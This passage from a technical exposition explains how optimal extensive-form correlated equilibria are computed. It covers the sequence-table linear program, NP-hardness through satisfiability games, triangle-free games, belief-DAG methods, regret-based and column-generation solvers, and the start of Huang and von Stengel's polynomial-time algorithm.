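These calculations give every payoff pair possible in an EFCE of this game. The pairs form a triangle with corners at (0, 6), (4, 10) and (4.8, 6). Only the first corner is possible in an NFCE. The shape is harder to predict in larger games, and Farina used linear programs to plot it for small versions of Battleship and Sheriff, among others. He found a wide range of payoffs, so an algorithm that returns an arbitrary EFCE could return a poor one.

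### How small the program is

Let s₁ and s₂ be the numbers of sequences of the two players, and h₁ and h₂ the numbers of their information sets. The program has at most:

- s₁s₂ entries in the table z
- 1 + h₁s₂ + s₁h₂ consistency equations
- s₁ + s₂ variables u, and as many equations joining u to v
- s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ variables v
- s₁² + s₂² inequalities for v

There is also one equation to define each u. None of these numbers grows faster than the square of the size of the tree.

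In a very small game, the new program is bigger than the old one. The student and the professor each have four reduced strategies, so μ has 16 entries, while the table z has 35. But if the student has 30 signals to choose from instead of two, μ has 60·2³⁰ entries, about 64 billion, while the tree has only 183 points. The new program then has about 4,100 variables, 2,300 equations and 2,000 inequalities.

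A linear program whose size is quadratic in the number of sequences can still be large. If each player has 10,000 sequences, z could have 100 million entries, which is why later researchers looked for faster methods than general linear programming.

### What makes EFCE different from its neighbours

The same table also works for the two coarse concepts, EFCCE and NFCCE. In an EFCCE, a player at I decides whether to follow the advice before reading the slip, so the incentive constraints use z(σ(I), τ) instead of z(σ(I)c, τ). In an NFCCE, a player who refuses the advice knows nothing about the draw, so the constraints use only z(∅, τ) or z(σ, ∅). Farina and Sandholm note that the best equilibrium of either kind can be found in polynomial time in two-player games without chance moves.

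Aumann's NFCE works differently, and finding the best one is NP-hard even in these games. A player who reads the whole strategy before deciding can draw conclusions from all of it, including moves at information sets on different branches. The incentive constraints would need a probability for each complete strategy, which the table doesn't contain.

The AFCE is a more surprising exception, because it differs from an EFCE only in assuming that players follow the advice again after disobeying. Suppose a player is told to play c at I, plays something else, and later follows a recommendation at an information set that c would have ruled out. Calculating the payoff requires the joint probability of both recommendations and the other player's moves. The table has no entry for this probability, because the two recommendations belong to different branches and no sequence contains both.

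That alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since some other compact description might exist. Von Stengel and Forges left the question open in 2008. Cheval and colleagues later proved that deciding whether an AFCE can reach a given sum of payoffs is NP-complete, even with two players and no chance moves. So unless P = NP, AFCEs have no description as convenient as the one for EFCEs. Ending a player's advice after the first disobedience therefore makes the best equilibrium much easier to compute, even though it adds incentive conditions that an AFCE doesn't have to satisfy.

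## Why is the best equilibrium hard to find once chance or a third player enters?

The small linear program works because every table that satisfies the consistency constraints comes from some distribution μ. A single coin toss in the game can make this false, and the program then accepts tables that no mediator could produce. Adding a few more equations won't solve the problem, because finding the best EFCE in games with chance moves is NP-hard.

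### A table that adds up but cannot exist

Von Stengel and Forges show the failure in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* with the first version of the student and professor game, where chance decides whether the student is good or bad. The mediator has to prepare four slips: a signal for each type of student and a response to each signal. Consider a table like this one, which leaves out the row and column for the empty sequences:

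| | accept X | refuse X | accept Y | refuse Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good: X** | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| **Good: Y** | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| **Bad: X** | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| **Bad: Y** | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Every slip has probability ½, and all the consistency constraints hold. In each row, the two entries for the response to X add up to ½, as do the two for the response to Y. In each column, the two entries for the good student add up to ½, as do the two for the bad student.

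Now look for a profile that the mediator could draw. Suppose the good student's slip says X.

1. The entry for "Good: X" and "refuse X" is 0, so the professor must accept X.
2. The entry for "Good: X" and "refuse Y" is 0, so the professor must also accept Y.
3. The entry for "Bad: Y" and "accept X" is 0, so the bad student's slip must say X.
4. The entry for "Bad: X" and "accept Y" is 0, which rules out this profile too.

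If the good student's slip reads Y, the professor must refuse both signals. The bad student's slip then can't read X or Y, because the table gives probability 0 to "Bad: X" with "refuse X" and to "Bad: Y" with "refuse Y". The zeros exclude all 16 profiles, so no distribution produces this table.

The contradiction appears only when we combine all four blocks of the table. Without the block for the bad student and the response to Y, the mediator could toss a coin between "both types send X, accept everything" and "both types send Y, refuse everything". Each consistency constraint covers a single row or column, so all of them can hold despite the contradiction.

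When the student chooses to be good or bad, the drawn plan contains only one of the two signals, and the professor's recommendations have to fit only that one. When chance decides, the mediator must prepare both signals, and the response to X has to fit both at once. In the sampling procedure, the path to the professor's information set splits at the coin toss, so two reference sequences matter there, and the table has no entry that combines them.

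Every genuine correlation plan still satisfies the constraints, so the small program gives an upper bound on what a mediator can achieve. In the next game, this bound is too high.

### A logic puzzle inside a game

The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of truth values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Satisfiability is NP-complete, even if no clause has more than three literals. A small example is

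(x) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

Von Stengel and Forges turn any such formula into a game for two players:

1. Chance picks one of the clauses, each with the same probability.
2. Player 2 sees the clause and picks a literal in it.
3. Player 1 learns which variable the literal contains, but not the clause or whether the literal is negated. Player 1 then declares the variable true or false.
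4. Both players get 1 if the literal is true and 0 if it is false.

Player 1 has one information set per variable, so a strategy for player 1 assigns a truth value to every variable. A strategy for player 2 picks one literal from each clause. If player 2 picks a true literal whenever a clause has one, the expected payoff is the share of clauses that the assignment makes true.

| x | y | (x) | (not x or y) | (not x or not y) | Best payoff |
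|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | 2/3 |
| true | false | true | false | true | 2/3 |
| false | either | false | true | true | 2/3 |

No pair of strategies yields more than 2/3. A mediator can only randomize over such pairs, so no EFCE yields more either. Replacing the third clause with (not x or w) makes the formula satisfiable, and the players can then get 1 by making x, y and w all true.

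The best pair of strategies is always an equilibrium here, because the players share the same payoff and neither could raise it alone. The best EFCE therefore has a payoff of 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/m otherwise, where m is the number of clauses. The game tree is small, with 10m + 1 nodes if every clause has three literals. An algorithm that found the best EFCE in polynomial time would thus solve satisfiability in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

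This proof does not depend on when the players receive their recommendations. The best pair of strategies is also the best Nash equilibrium, the best NFCE and the best coarse equilibrium of each kind, so all of these are NP-hard to find in games with chance moves.

For the unsatisfiable formula, the small linear program would report 5/6 instead of 2/3. It would use a table in which x and y are each true with probability ½ and the slips for the last two clauses are as follows:

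- For (not x or y), the slip names y exactly when x is true, and also exactly when y is true.
- For (not x or not y), the slip names "not y" exactly when x is true, and also exactly when y is false.

Each of these relations is possible alone, and every recommended literal in these two clauses is true. The first clause is true half the time, so the payoff is (½ + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6. But the first line implies that x and y always have the same value, and the second implies that their values always differ. This is the same impossible table as in the signalling game, with variables and clauses in place of students and signals.

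Chu and Halpern gave an earlier and very similar reduction in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*. In their game, chance picks a clause and a literal in it. Player 1 sees the literal's variable, player 2 sees the clause, and they score only if player 2 names the literal that chance picked and player 1 makes it true. The problem stays hard even if what each player sees always narrows chance's choice to at most three possibilities.

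Chu and Halpern also explain why chance is essential. Without it, players with a common payoff could find the best leaf and play towards it. With chance, they need a plan that works well on many branches at once, and a single decision about x affects every clause that contains x.

### A third player in place of chance

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* that finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in two-player games with chance moves, and in three-player games even without them.

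Letting player 3 pick the clause is one way to show this. Player 3 gets 1 if the chosen literal is false and 0 if it is true, and the other two players' payoffs stay the same.

If the formula is satisfiable, the mediator can recommend a satisfying assignment and a true literal from each clause. Player 3 then gets 0 whichever clause they pick, so they have no reason to disobey. The three payoffs sum to 2.

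If the formula is not satisfiable, every assignment the mediator might draw makes at least one of the m clauses false. Some clause is therefore false with probability at least 1/m, and player 3 could ignore the mediator and always pick that clause. An EFCE must give player 3 at least as much as this deviation would, so the payoffs sum to at most 2 − 1/m. In the example, the mediator can do no better than draw each row of the truth table with probability 1/3. Player 3 then gets 1/3 and the others get 2/3 each.

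In the proof for two players, only a chance move could separate two paths that pass through the same information sets in opposite orders. In a three-player game, a move by player 3 can separate them too, and it causes the same difficulty as a chance move for players who can't observe it.

### What the hardness rules out

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can generate linear constraints that describe all the EFCEs of every game with chance moves or three players. If one could, we could decide whether a formula is satisfiable by solving one linear program.

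Finding an EFCE, not necessarily the best one, is easy in the satisfiability game. The players start with any truth values and any choice of literals. Player 2 switches to a true literal wherever a clause has one, and then player 1 gives each variable the value that makes most of its chosen literals true. They repeat this until neither can improve. Each improvement makes at least one more of the chosen literals true, so there are at most m improvements. The players end up in a Nash equilibrium, which is also an EFCE.

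An equilibrium can pay less than the best one. In the game for the satisfiable formula (x) and (not x or y) and (not x or w), suppose player 1 makes x false and player 2 picks "not x" in the last two clauses. They get 2/3. If only player 1 switches, making x true, the first clause becomes true but player 2's literals in the other two become false, and the payoff drops to 1/3. Player 2 can't improve the payoff alone, because the first clause contains only x. To get 1, both players would have to switch together.

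Finding an almost optimal equilibrium is also hard in general. Chu and Halpern state that essentially the same argument shows that it is NP-hard to guarantee a payoff within some fixed fraction of the optimum.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, though. An algorithm can find the best equilibrium in polynomial time in some games with chance moves, including all two-player games in which both players see every chance move.

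### Short proofs that a good equilibrium exists

The satisfiability game shows that it is NP-hard even to decide whether some EFCE has a sum of expected payoffs of at least a given number. Cheval and colleagues proved that this decision problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, for games with chance moves and any number of players.

The obvious way to prove a "yes" answer is to give the equilibrium itself, but μ could put positive probability on exponentially many profiles. Cheval and colleagues show that an optimal EFCE never needs that many.

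Their first step is to list the probabilities that appear in the inequalities for trigger deviations. There is a μ(z) for each leaf z, and a μ(I, a, z) for each recommendation a at an information set I that a player might have disobeyed on the way to z. The total is at most the product of the numbers of players, information sets, leaves and moves.

This list stays short with many players, unlike an earlier generalisation of relevant pairs, which included every combination of sequences in which each pair is relevant. Suppose n players take turns, and each either ends the game or passes the move on. One path runs through all n information sets, so the earlier definition includes all 3ⁿ combinations. With 20 players, the tree has only 41 points but about 3.5 billion combinations.

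The second step uses Carathéodory's theorem. Any weighted average of points in d-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points. Each profile gives a list of d zeros and ones, one for each probability that matters, and μ averages these lists. Some distribution over at most d + 1 profiles therefore gives the same average, with the same payoffs and incentives.

If the student in the signalling game has 30 signals to choose from instead of two, there are 900·2³⁰ profiles, or about 966 billion. But the list has only 3,600 entries, so every EFCE has an equivalent that uses at most 3,601 profiles.

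A proof of "yes" consists of these few profiles, and the hard part is choosing them. To check the proof, a computer solves a small linear program for their weights, subject to the incentive constraints and the required payoff sum. Impossible tables can't arise because every entry comes from actual profiles.

The mediator can therefore always store an optimal EFCE compactly, even if finding it takes too long. The same method shows that the question is in NP for AFCE and the coarse concepts. It does not show this for NFCE, where the best equilibrium can require exponentially many profiles.

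### Why a looser concept can be harder

The best AFCE is hard to find even with two players and no chance moves, although AFCE is a looser concept than EFCE. Cheval and colleagues proved this with another game built from a formula.

One player, the spoiler, wants to show that the formula is false, and the other, the solver, wants to make it true.

1. The spoiler either ends the game or picks a clause.
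2. After picking a clause, the spoiler picks a literal in it.
3. The solver learns only which variable the literal contains, and declares it true or false.

If the spoiler ends the game at once or the literal is true, the spoiler gets −1 and the solver gets 2. If the literal is false, both get 0. The payoffs therefore sum to 1 or 0.

Suppose the formula is satisfiable. The mediator recommends that the spoiler end the game, and gives the solver a satisfying assignment. For each clause, it also prepares a recommendation that the spoiler pick a literal that is true under that assignment. In an AFCE, a spoiler who disobeys the first recommendation and picks a clause must follow the next one. The spoiler then picks a true literal and still gets −1, so disobeying gains nothing. These recommendations form an AFCE with a payoff sum of 1.

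Suppose instead that the formula is not satisfiable and an AFCE still has a payoff sum of 1. The spoiler then always gets −1. Take any profile that the mediator might draw. Its truth values make some clause false, so the literal recommended for that clause is also false. A spoiler who always picks this clause at the start gets 0 whenever the mediator draws that profile, and never less than −1. This deviation is profitable, so no such AFCE exists.

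A payoff sum of 1 is therefore possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The construction also shows that deciding whether a game has an AFCE in which the mediator doesn't randomise is NP-complete. Finding some AFCE still takes only polynomial time if randomisation is allowed.

The best EFCE of the same game is easy to find because we need only check whether some variable x appears both as "x" and as "not x". A spoiler who disobeys can now pick any literal, whatever the second slip says. If x appears in both forms, one of the two literals is false at least half the time. The spoiler can pick that one and get at least −½, so the payoff sum is at most ½. The mediator can reach ½ by making x true or false at random and recommending each of the two literals equally often. If no variable appears in both forms, the solver can make every literal true and the sum is 1.

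In an AFCE, the mediator must find a true literal for every clause at once, which is the satisfiability problem. The slips with these literals are for decision points that come after a first move the spoiler is told not to make. An AFCE can depend on such slips, which an EFCE can leave out.

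## In which larger classes of games can the best equilibrium still be computed?

The hardness proof depends on a chance move that one of the players doesn't see. In many games, though, both players see every chance move. In Goofspiel, for example, the prize cards come up in random order, and both players see each one before bidding on it. Farina and Sandholm showed in 2020 that the small linear program still finds the best EFCE of such games. For games with hidden chance moves or more than two players, Zhang and colleagues found an algorithm whose running time depends on how much the players can hide from each other.

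### Three versions of the signalling game

In the signalling game, chance decides the student's type, and the student's information sets are "good" and "bad". The professor's information sets, and their connections to the student's (pairs of sets that lie on a common path), depend on what the professor sees.

| The professor sees | Professor's information sets | Connected pairs | Small program |
|---|---|---|---|
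| neither type nor signal | one | good and bad, each with the professor's only set | correct |
| only the type | "type good", "type bad" | good with "type good", bad with "type bad" | correct |
| only the signal | "after X", "after Y" | all four combinations | can fail |

The last row is the original game, where the contradiction that made the table impossible ran in a loop from the good student's signal to the response to X, to the bad student's signal, to the response to Y, and back to the good student's signal. The other two versions have no such loop.

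Farina and Sandholm's condition excludes these loops. Let I₁ and I₂ be two information sets of player 1 that follow the same sequence of player 1's moves, so that one plan may need a move at both. Let J₁ and J₂ be two such information sets of player 2. A game is triangle-free if no such four sets have all three connections I₁–J₁, I₂–J₂ and I₁–J₂. A computer can check this condition in polynomial time. In every triangle-free two-player game with perfect recall, each table that satisfies the consistency constraints comes from some distribution μ, so the linear programs for EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE work without changes.

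The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because three connections can violate it, but a loop needs four. Suppose chance sends the players to I₁ and J₁, to I₁ and J₂, or to I₂ and J₂, but never to I₂ and J₁, and each player moves once. This game isn't triangle-free, but the mediator can still produce every consistent table by drawing the move at J₁, then the move at I₁ given the move at J₁, then J₂ given I₁, and then I₂ given J₂.

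### Why chance moves that everyone sees are harmless

Every two-player game in which both players see all chance moves is triangle-free. To see why, suppose one path passes through I₁ and J₁ and another through I₂ and J₂. The two paths must separate somewhere.

As in the proof for games without chance moves, neither player can separate the two paths, because each player makes the same moves on the way to both of their own information sets. The paths also cannot separate only after I₁, because the second path would then pass through both I₁ and I₂, and player 1's move at the earlier set would be part of the sequence leading to the later one. The same argument applies to J₁ and J₂, so the paths separate at a chance move.

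If both players see that chance move, player 1 knows at I₁ that it went one way, and player 2 knows at J₂ that it went the other way. No path can pass through both sets, so I₁ and J₂ are not connected. In a game without chance moves, the two paths can't exist.

Some games with hidden chance moves also pass the test, such as the version in which the professor sees neither the type nor the signal.

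### Filling in the table one split at a time

In a triangle-free game, a simple procedure generates every consistent table. For the professor who sees nothing, it works as follows:

1. Split z(∅, ∅) = 1 between "accept" and "refuse".
2. Split the probability of "accept" between X and Y for the good student, and split the same number again for the bad student. Do the same for "refuse".
3. Add up the entries in each row to get the probabilities of the student's own slips, such as "good: X".

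The order matters. If we started with the student and gave every signal probability ½, we would then have to split each of the four rows between "accept" and "refuse". The total probability of "accept" must be the same across the good student's two rows as across the bad student's two rows, but this order wouldn't ensure that. One pair might add up to 0.3 and the other to 0.8.

Farina and Sandholm's algorithm therefore counts how many of the opponent's information sets each set still has to fit, and starts with the one that has to fit more. Here it starts with the professor's only set, which has to fit two, while each of the student's sets has to fit one. When the professor sees only the signal, all four sets have to fit two, and no order works.

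Farina and colleagues had introduced the basic step in 2019, for games without chance moves, under the name "scaled extension". It extends a set 𝒳 of partly filled tables with new entries:

𝒳 ◁ʰ 𝒴 = {(x, y) : x ∈ 𝒳, y ∈ h(x)·𝒴}

Here h is a linear function that maps the partial table x to a number, and h(x)·𝒴 is the set 𝒴 with every element multiplied by h(x). When we split the probability of "accept", h(x) is that probability and 𝒴 is the set of all pairs of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. When we add up a row, h(x) is the row's sum and 𝒴 contains only the number 1.

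This construction also proves that the small program is correct. Each 𝒴 has corners made of zeros and ones, and extending a zero-one table by such a corner gives another zero-one table. Every corner of the finished set therefore consists of zeros and ones, which is the condition for the set to contain only correlation plans.

The procedure takes time proportional to the number of entries in the table, which is at most quadratic in the size of the game. For Goofspiel with five cards per player, the table has 36 million entries, and Farina and Sandholm's program computed the sequence of steps in 44 seconds.

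### A mediator who has to forget

For games that fail the test, Zhang and colleagues add the mediator to the game as a player. The mediator recommends a move at each information set, and the player who moves there obeys or disobeys. The mediator's payoff is the objective, such as the sum of the players' payoffs. The best EFCE is the mediator's best strategy among those that make obedience optimal for every player. The enlarged game is only polynomially bigger than the original.

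The difficulty is that the mediator must not remember what happened at other players' information sets. When it advises a professor who has received X, it can't know whether the student is good. Otherwise it could recommend "accept" only for good students, which is impossible with envelopes prepared in advance. The mediator therefore lacks perfect recall. The short list of equations for a realisation plan works only with perfect recall, and optimising a player's strategy without it is NP-hard in general.

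Zhang and colleagues get around this by having the mediator plan for several information sets at once. They use the team belief DAG, which they first developed for teams whose members can't communicate. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a tree except that branches can merge. Each decision node in the team belief DAG represents a belief, which is a set of points in the game that the mediator may be unable to tell apart now or later.

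1. At each belief, the mediator chooses a move for every information set that the belief touches.
2. The graph then collects all points that play could reach next, including those that a player reaches by disobeying.
3. It divides these points into groups that the mediator will never confuse with each other. Each group is a new belief.

In the signalling game, the good and the bad student belong to the same belief because either could lead to the professor's information set after X. The mediator therefore chooses both students' slips together, which gives four options. For each option, there is one belief after X and one after Y. The linear program contains the joint probability of both students' slips and the response to X, and the joint probability of both slips and the response to Y.

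This is enough to exclude the impossible table. In that table, the two students' slips must match in the entries for the response to X and differ in the entries for the response to Y. The new program applies both requirements to the same four numbers, which would all have to be 0.

With M signals, the graph has M² options for the student's slips and 2M³ for the professor's responses. For 30 signals, that is 54,900 options in total, compared with about 966 billion profiles. Adding types increases the number of options much faster than adding signals does, because with T types the mediator has to choose T slips at once, which gives Mᵀ options.

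### How the size depends on hidden information

Zhang and colleagues measure hidden information with a number k, the information complexity of the game. They group the points at each depth of the tree, putting two points in the same group if a chain of shared information sets, at that depth or later, links them. For each group, they list every player's most recent information set at every point, leaving out duplicates. The length of the longest list is k.

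In the signalling game, the list for the group after X is "good", "bad" and "after X", so k is 3 for any number of signals. If chance deals each of n players one of T possible hands and everything else is public, k is nT. Three-player Kuhn poker with a four-card deck therefore has k = 3 × 4 = 12.

Let b be the largest number of moves at any decision point, and d the depth of the tree. Apart from factors polynomial in the size of the game, the linear programs have the following sizes:

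| Concept | Any game | All players' moves public |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | (b + 1)ᵏ | 3ᵏ |
| EFCCE | (b + d − 1)ᵏ | dᵏ |
| EFCE | (bd)ᵏ | (bd)ᵏ |

The bound for EFCE comes from counting what can happen at each of the k information sets. The player either has obeyed so far and receives one of b recommendations, or disobeyed one of b recommendations at one of at most d − 1 earlier sets, which makes b + b(d − 1) = bd possibilities. In an NFCCE, nobody disobeys during play, so the only alternative to the b recommendations is that the drawn plan never leads to the set.

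For a fixed k, the program's size is polynomial in the size of the game. Zhang and colleagues believe theirs is the first polynomial-time method even for games where two players have two possible hands each and all later play is public. The method requires all points of an information set to have the same depth. This excludes a few unusual games, such as the one in which the order of the players' second moves forms a cycle.

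In two-player games where both players see all chance moves, the program stays polynomial even if k grows with the game. Each belief then reduces to one information set and one sequence of the other player, and the entries of the small table require no other information.

The belief graph doesn't replace the test for triangles. Suppose the student has 30 possible types and two signals, and the professor sees neither the type nor the signal. This game is triangle-free, so the small program works. The belief graph follows the order of play, so it starts with the slips for all 30 types, which can be chosen in 2³⁰ ways. Farina and Sandholm's procedure avoids this by starting with the professor.

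### The cost of keeping track of disobedience

The depth d appears in the bounds for EFCE and EFCCE but not in the one for NFCCE. To show that this difference is unavoidable, Zhang and colleagues use the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains m members who are all linked to each other. Complexity theorists widely believe that no algorithm solves this problem in time f(m) times a fixed power of the network's size, where f is any function and the power does not depend on m. Every algorithm would then become drastically slower on large networks as m grows.

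The proof turns the network into a game for two players:

1. Chance privately gives player 1 a number from 1 to m.
2. Player 1 gets a series of chances to leave, one for each member of the network. Leaving at the 17th stands for choosing member 17.
3. If player 1 never leaves, player 2 receives a number and gets a similar series of chances.

Every decision has only two options, and k is 2m, but the tree gets deeper as the network grows. An EFCE table for this game contains the joint probability that player 1's slips recommend leaving at the 17th chance and player 2's recommend leaving at the 23rd. A linear function of these entries can reward the mediator for choosing the same member when both players have the same number, and linked members when their numbers differ. This function can reach its highest possible value exactly when the network has a clique of size m.

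If player 1 obeys a recommendation to leave, player 2 never moves, so the joint probability matters only if player 1 disobeys. The tables for EFCE and EFCCE have to include it, but the table for NFCCE doesn't, because under NFCCE players can refuse the advice only before the game starts.

This result is about maximising any linear function of the table, including some that no mediator could have as an objective. An algorithm might still find the best EFCE without solving this more general problem, but Zhang and colleagues know of none.

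### Letting the mediator remember

Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2022 that a mediator with a perfect memory is easier to optimise than one that forgets. In a communication equilibrium, the mediator remembers every report, so the usual equations for a player with perfect recall describe its strategies. A polynomial-size linear program then finds the best equilibrium for any number of players, with or without chance moves.

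Two simplifications keep this program small. It only has to let one player at a time lie or disobey, since an equilibrium has to deter only individual deviations. It also treats any lie that the mediator could immediately detect as silence. Each situation can then be described by a point of the original tree and the sequence that the deviating player claims to have followed, so the program's size is at most the number of points times the number of sequences. If players can stay silent but can't lie, the program's size is almost linear in the size of the tree.

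A polynomial-size linear program isn't always faster to solve. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) timed these linear programs on 23 games. In a Battleship game with 23,839 nodes, computing the best EFCE took 9 seconds, while computing the best communication equilibrium was still unfinished after an hour. In three-player Leduc poker (a small poker game with two betting rounds) with 12,688 nodes, the best EFCE took more than 21 minutes and the best communication equilibrium took 12 seconds. The EFCE problem was already easy in Battleship because the game has no chance moves, whereas poker deals each player a hidden card. When players couldn't lie, the program took at most 2 seconds in both games.

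### Replacing the linear program with a contest

Even the small linear program can need too much memory. *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) recast the problem as a zero-sum game between two sides. The first side picks a correlation plan, and the second picks a trigger deviation and tries to maximize its gain. The first side can prevent a positive gain only by picking an EFCE. To find an equilibrium with a welfare of at least τ, it is enough to restrict the first side to plans with at least that welfare.

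Later in 2019, Farina and colleagues had both sides play this contest repeatedly using regret minimisers. A side's regret is how much better its best fixed choice would have done over all rounds. If both sides' regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average choices approach a solution. Scaled extension allows a separate small regret minimiser to handle each split in the table, so a round takes time proportional to the number of entries.

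The regret method was tested on finding any EFCE, not the best one, in three Battleship games with boards of three by two cells. The games' tables had 3.9 million, 26 million and 111 million entries. On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the commercial solver Gurobi could solve the linear program only for the smallest game. The largest would have needed more than 500 GB, while the regret method used no more than 2 GB. On the smallest game, Gurobi reached high precision sooner than the regret method, not counting Gurobi's setup time.

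The gap was similar for five-card Goofspiel in 2020. Gurobi used about 200 GB of memory, took 90 minutes to prepare and then needed over 20 minutes for each step. The regret method took 6 seconds per round and reduced the constraint error to 0.01 in four minutes.

### Adding plans only when they help

Column generation starts with a short list of plans instead of all of them. It finds the best equilibrium the mediator can make by mixing the plans on the list, then searches for the new plan that would improve the result the most. It adds that plan to the list and repeats until no plan would improve the result, which means the equilibrium is optimal. The search uses integer programming, which can take exponential time but is often fast in practice.

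Each plan on the list pairs a fixed strategy of one player with a possibly random strategy of the other. An earlier, one-sided method always fixed the same player's strategy. Zhang and colleagues' two-sided method can keep either player's strategy from the list and choose a new one for the other player, so the same list covers many more mixtures.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in March 2022, with 64 GB of memory and a six-hour limit. The table gives each method's time for finding the EFCE with the highest welfare.

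| Game | Leaves | k | Small program | One-sided | Two-sided | Belief graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 1,072 | 8 | 0.28 s | 36 min 46 s | 2 min 1 s | 0.17 s |
| Battleship | 191,916 | 12 | out of memory | over 6 h | out of memory | 1 min 55 s |
| Battleship | 969,516 | 12 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | 57 min 12 s |
| Sheriff | 5,632 | 12 | 6.45 s | over 6 h | over 6 h | 2.46 s |
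| Ride-sharing | 484 | 15 | not valid | 0.56 s | 0.41 s | 0.16 s |
| Ride-sharing | 4,096 | 44 | not valid | over 6 h | 6 min 35 s | out of memory |

In the ride-sharing game, two drivers start at random places on a road network and compete for passengers. They see each other only when they are in the same place or neighbouring ones, so the game isn't triangle-free and the small program can give a wrong answer. With k = 44, the belief graph no longer fits in memory. Since k is easy to compute, a user can choose between the two methods in advance.

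The running times also follow the same order as the theoretical bounds. In the Battleship game with 191,916 leaves, computing the best NFCCE with the belief graph took 3 seconds, the best EFCCE took 33 seconds, and the best EFCE took almost 2 minutes.

It also works for three players, where the running time can depend far more on k than on the size of the tree. In the journal version of February 2026, Kuhn poker with five cards took 39 seconds for a tree with 780 leaves, because k was 15. A bridge endgame with all cards face up took 17 seconds for a tree with 379,008 leaves, with k = 3.

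### Learning the best equilibrium

In the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues, the mediator's payoff is the objective minus λ times the total amount that the players could gain by deviating, where λ is a fixed penalty. The method turns this into an ordinary zero-sum game by having chance secretly decide whether an adversary takes over one of the players. The mediator must give advice without knowing whether this has happened.

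In Chicken, λ has to be at least ¾ if the mediator wants to maximise the sum of payoffs. The best equilibrium has a sum of 10.5. If the mediator always recommended yield–yield, the sum would be 12, but each player could gain 1 by daring. With λ = ½, the mediator would get 12 − ½·2 = 11 from recommending yield–yield, so it would prefer that to the equilibrium. When λ is above ¾, yield–yield gives the mediator less than 10.5, so the equilibrium is better.

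Other games may need a much larger λ, which magnifies the effect of small errors in solving the contest. A second version avoids this problem. It tests whether an equilibrium with an objective of at least τ exists, and repeatedly halves the range of possible values for τ. In Chicken, starting from the range 0 to 12, it would find that 6, 9 and 10.5 are possible and 11.25 is not. The adversary chooses between exploiting the shortfall from τ and exploiting a player's incentives, so the payoffs stay within a fixed range.

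With standard regret minimisers, halving the error takes up to 16 times as many rounds. Minimisers that predict the next round from the previous one reduce this factor to four. Each round still uses the belief graph to handle the mediator's forgetfulness, so the exponential dependence on k remains.

The experiments stopped at an error of 1% of the payoff range and had a time limit of one hour. For the best EFCE, learning finished on 18 of the 23 games and the linear program on 14. In the Leduc game where the linear program took more than 21 minutes, learning took 7 seconds. The learning times are the best over several settings, so anyone who has to find good settings first would need longer. Both methods failed on the larger ride-sharing game, which two-sided column generation had solved in under seven minutes the year before.

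The version with a threshold works with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the table of strategies. Zhang and colleagues used it to design a four-round auction for two bidders that was too large for exact methods. However, they computed a communication equilibrium, in which the mediator is allowed to remember the bids.

In July 2025, Cheval and colleagues still cited algorithms from 2020 to 2022 as the practical ways to compute an optimal EFCE. Zhang and colleagues' journal article mentions a newer method that combines the belief graph with column generation, which they had suggested as future work. They report that it has the strengths of both, so users no longer have to choose between them based on k.

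## How can one equilibrium be found in polynomial time in every game?

Finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in games with hidden chance moves or a third player, but a mediator who only needs the players to obey can use any EFCE. When von Stengel and Forges defined the concept, they left open whether an algorithm could always find one in polynomial time. *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (Huang and von Stengel, 2008) gives an algorithm that does so for every game tree with perfect recall, for any number of players and with or without chance moves.

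Huang and von Stengel relied on a 1989 proof by Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler, which uses duality to show that correlated equilibria exist in games given as payoff tables. The existence proof that goes through Nash equilibria doesn't yield a polynomial-time algorithm, because no one knows how to find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time.

### Cancelling the opponent's deviations

The proof uses a contest like the one behind the regret method. The mediator picks μ, and an opponent picks a player and a deviation, such as "dare when told to yield". The opponent's payoff is the amount that player would gain by deviating, which is negative if the player would lose.

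Now suppose the opponent moves first, by putting weights on several deviations, and the mediator sees the weights before responding. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, a side that may randomise does no worse by moving first. So if the mediator can hold the weighted gain to at most 0 whatever the weights are, some single μ holds the gain from every deviation to at most 0.

Such an answer always exists. Take a player with two moves, a and b, and suppose the opponent puts weight 2 on switching from a to b and weight 1 on switching from b to a. The mediator recommends a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, independently of what the other players are told. If U(a) and U(b) are the player's expected payoffs from the two moves, the weighted gain is

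2·⅓·[U(b) − U(a)] + 1·⅔·[U(a) − U(b)] = 0.

The two switches move equal amounts of probability in opposite directions, so they cancel whatever the payoffs are. With more moves, the mediator needs probabilities x that satisfy

x(a)·Σ y(a, b) = Σ x(c)·y(c, a) for every move a,

where y(a, b) is the weight on switching from a to b, and the sums run over b and c. The left side is what the switches take away from a, and the right side is what they bring to it. If the weights are 2 on a to b, 1 on b to c and 1 on c to a, the solution is 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. These equations describe the steady state of a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states at fixed rates, and such a steady state always exists. Von Stengel calls this "neutralizing" the deviation plan.

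The terms cancel only if the recommendations are independent. If the other players' moves depended on whether this player was told a or b, U(a) would differ between the two brackets.

The mediator's answer to one set of weights is usually not an equilibrium. If the opponent uses the weights above for both players in Chicken, with a as yield and b as dare, the mediator has each player dare with probability 2/3. A player who is told to dare then expects 7/3, but would get 10/3 by yielding. The opponent could then move all the weight to the switch from dare to yield, and the mediator would need a new answer.

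### Building the answer down the tree

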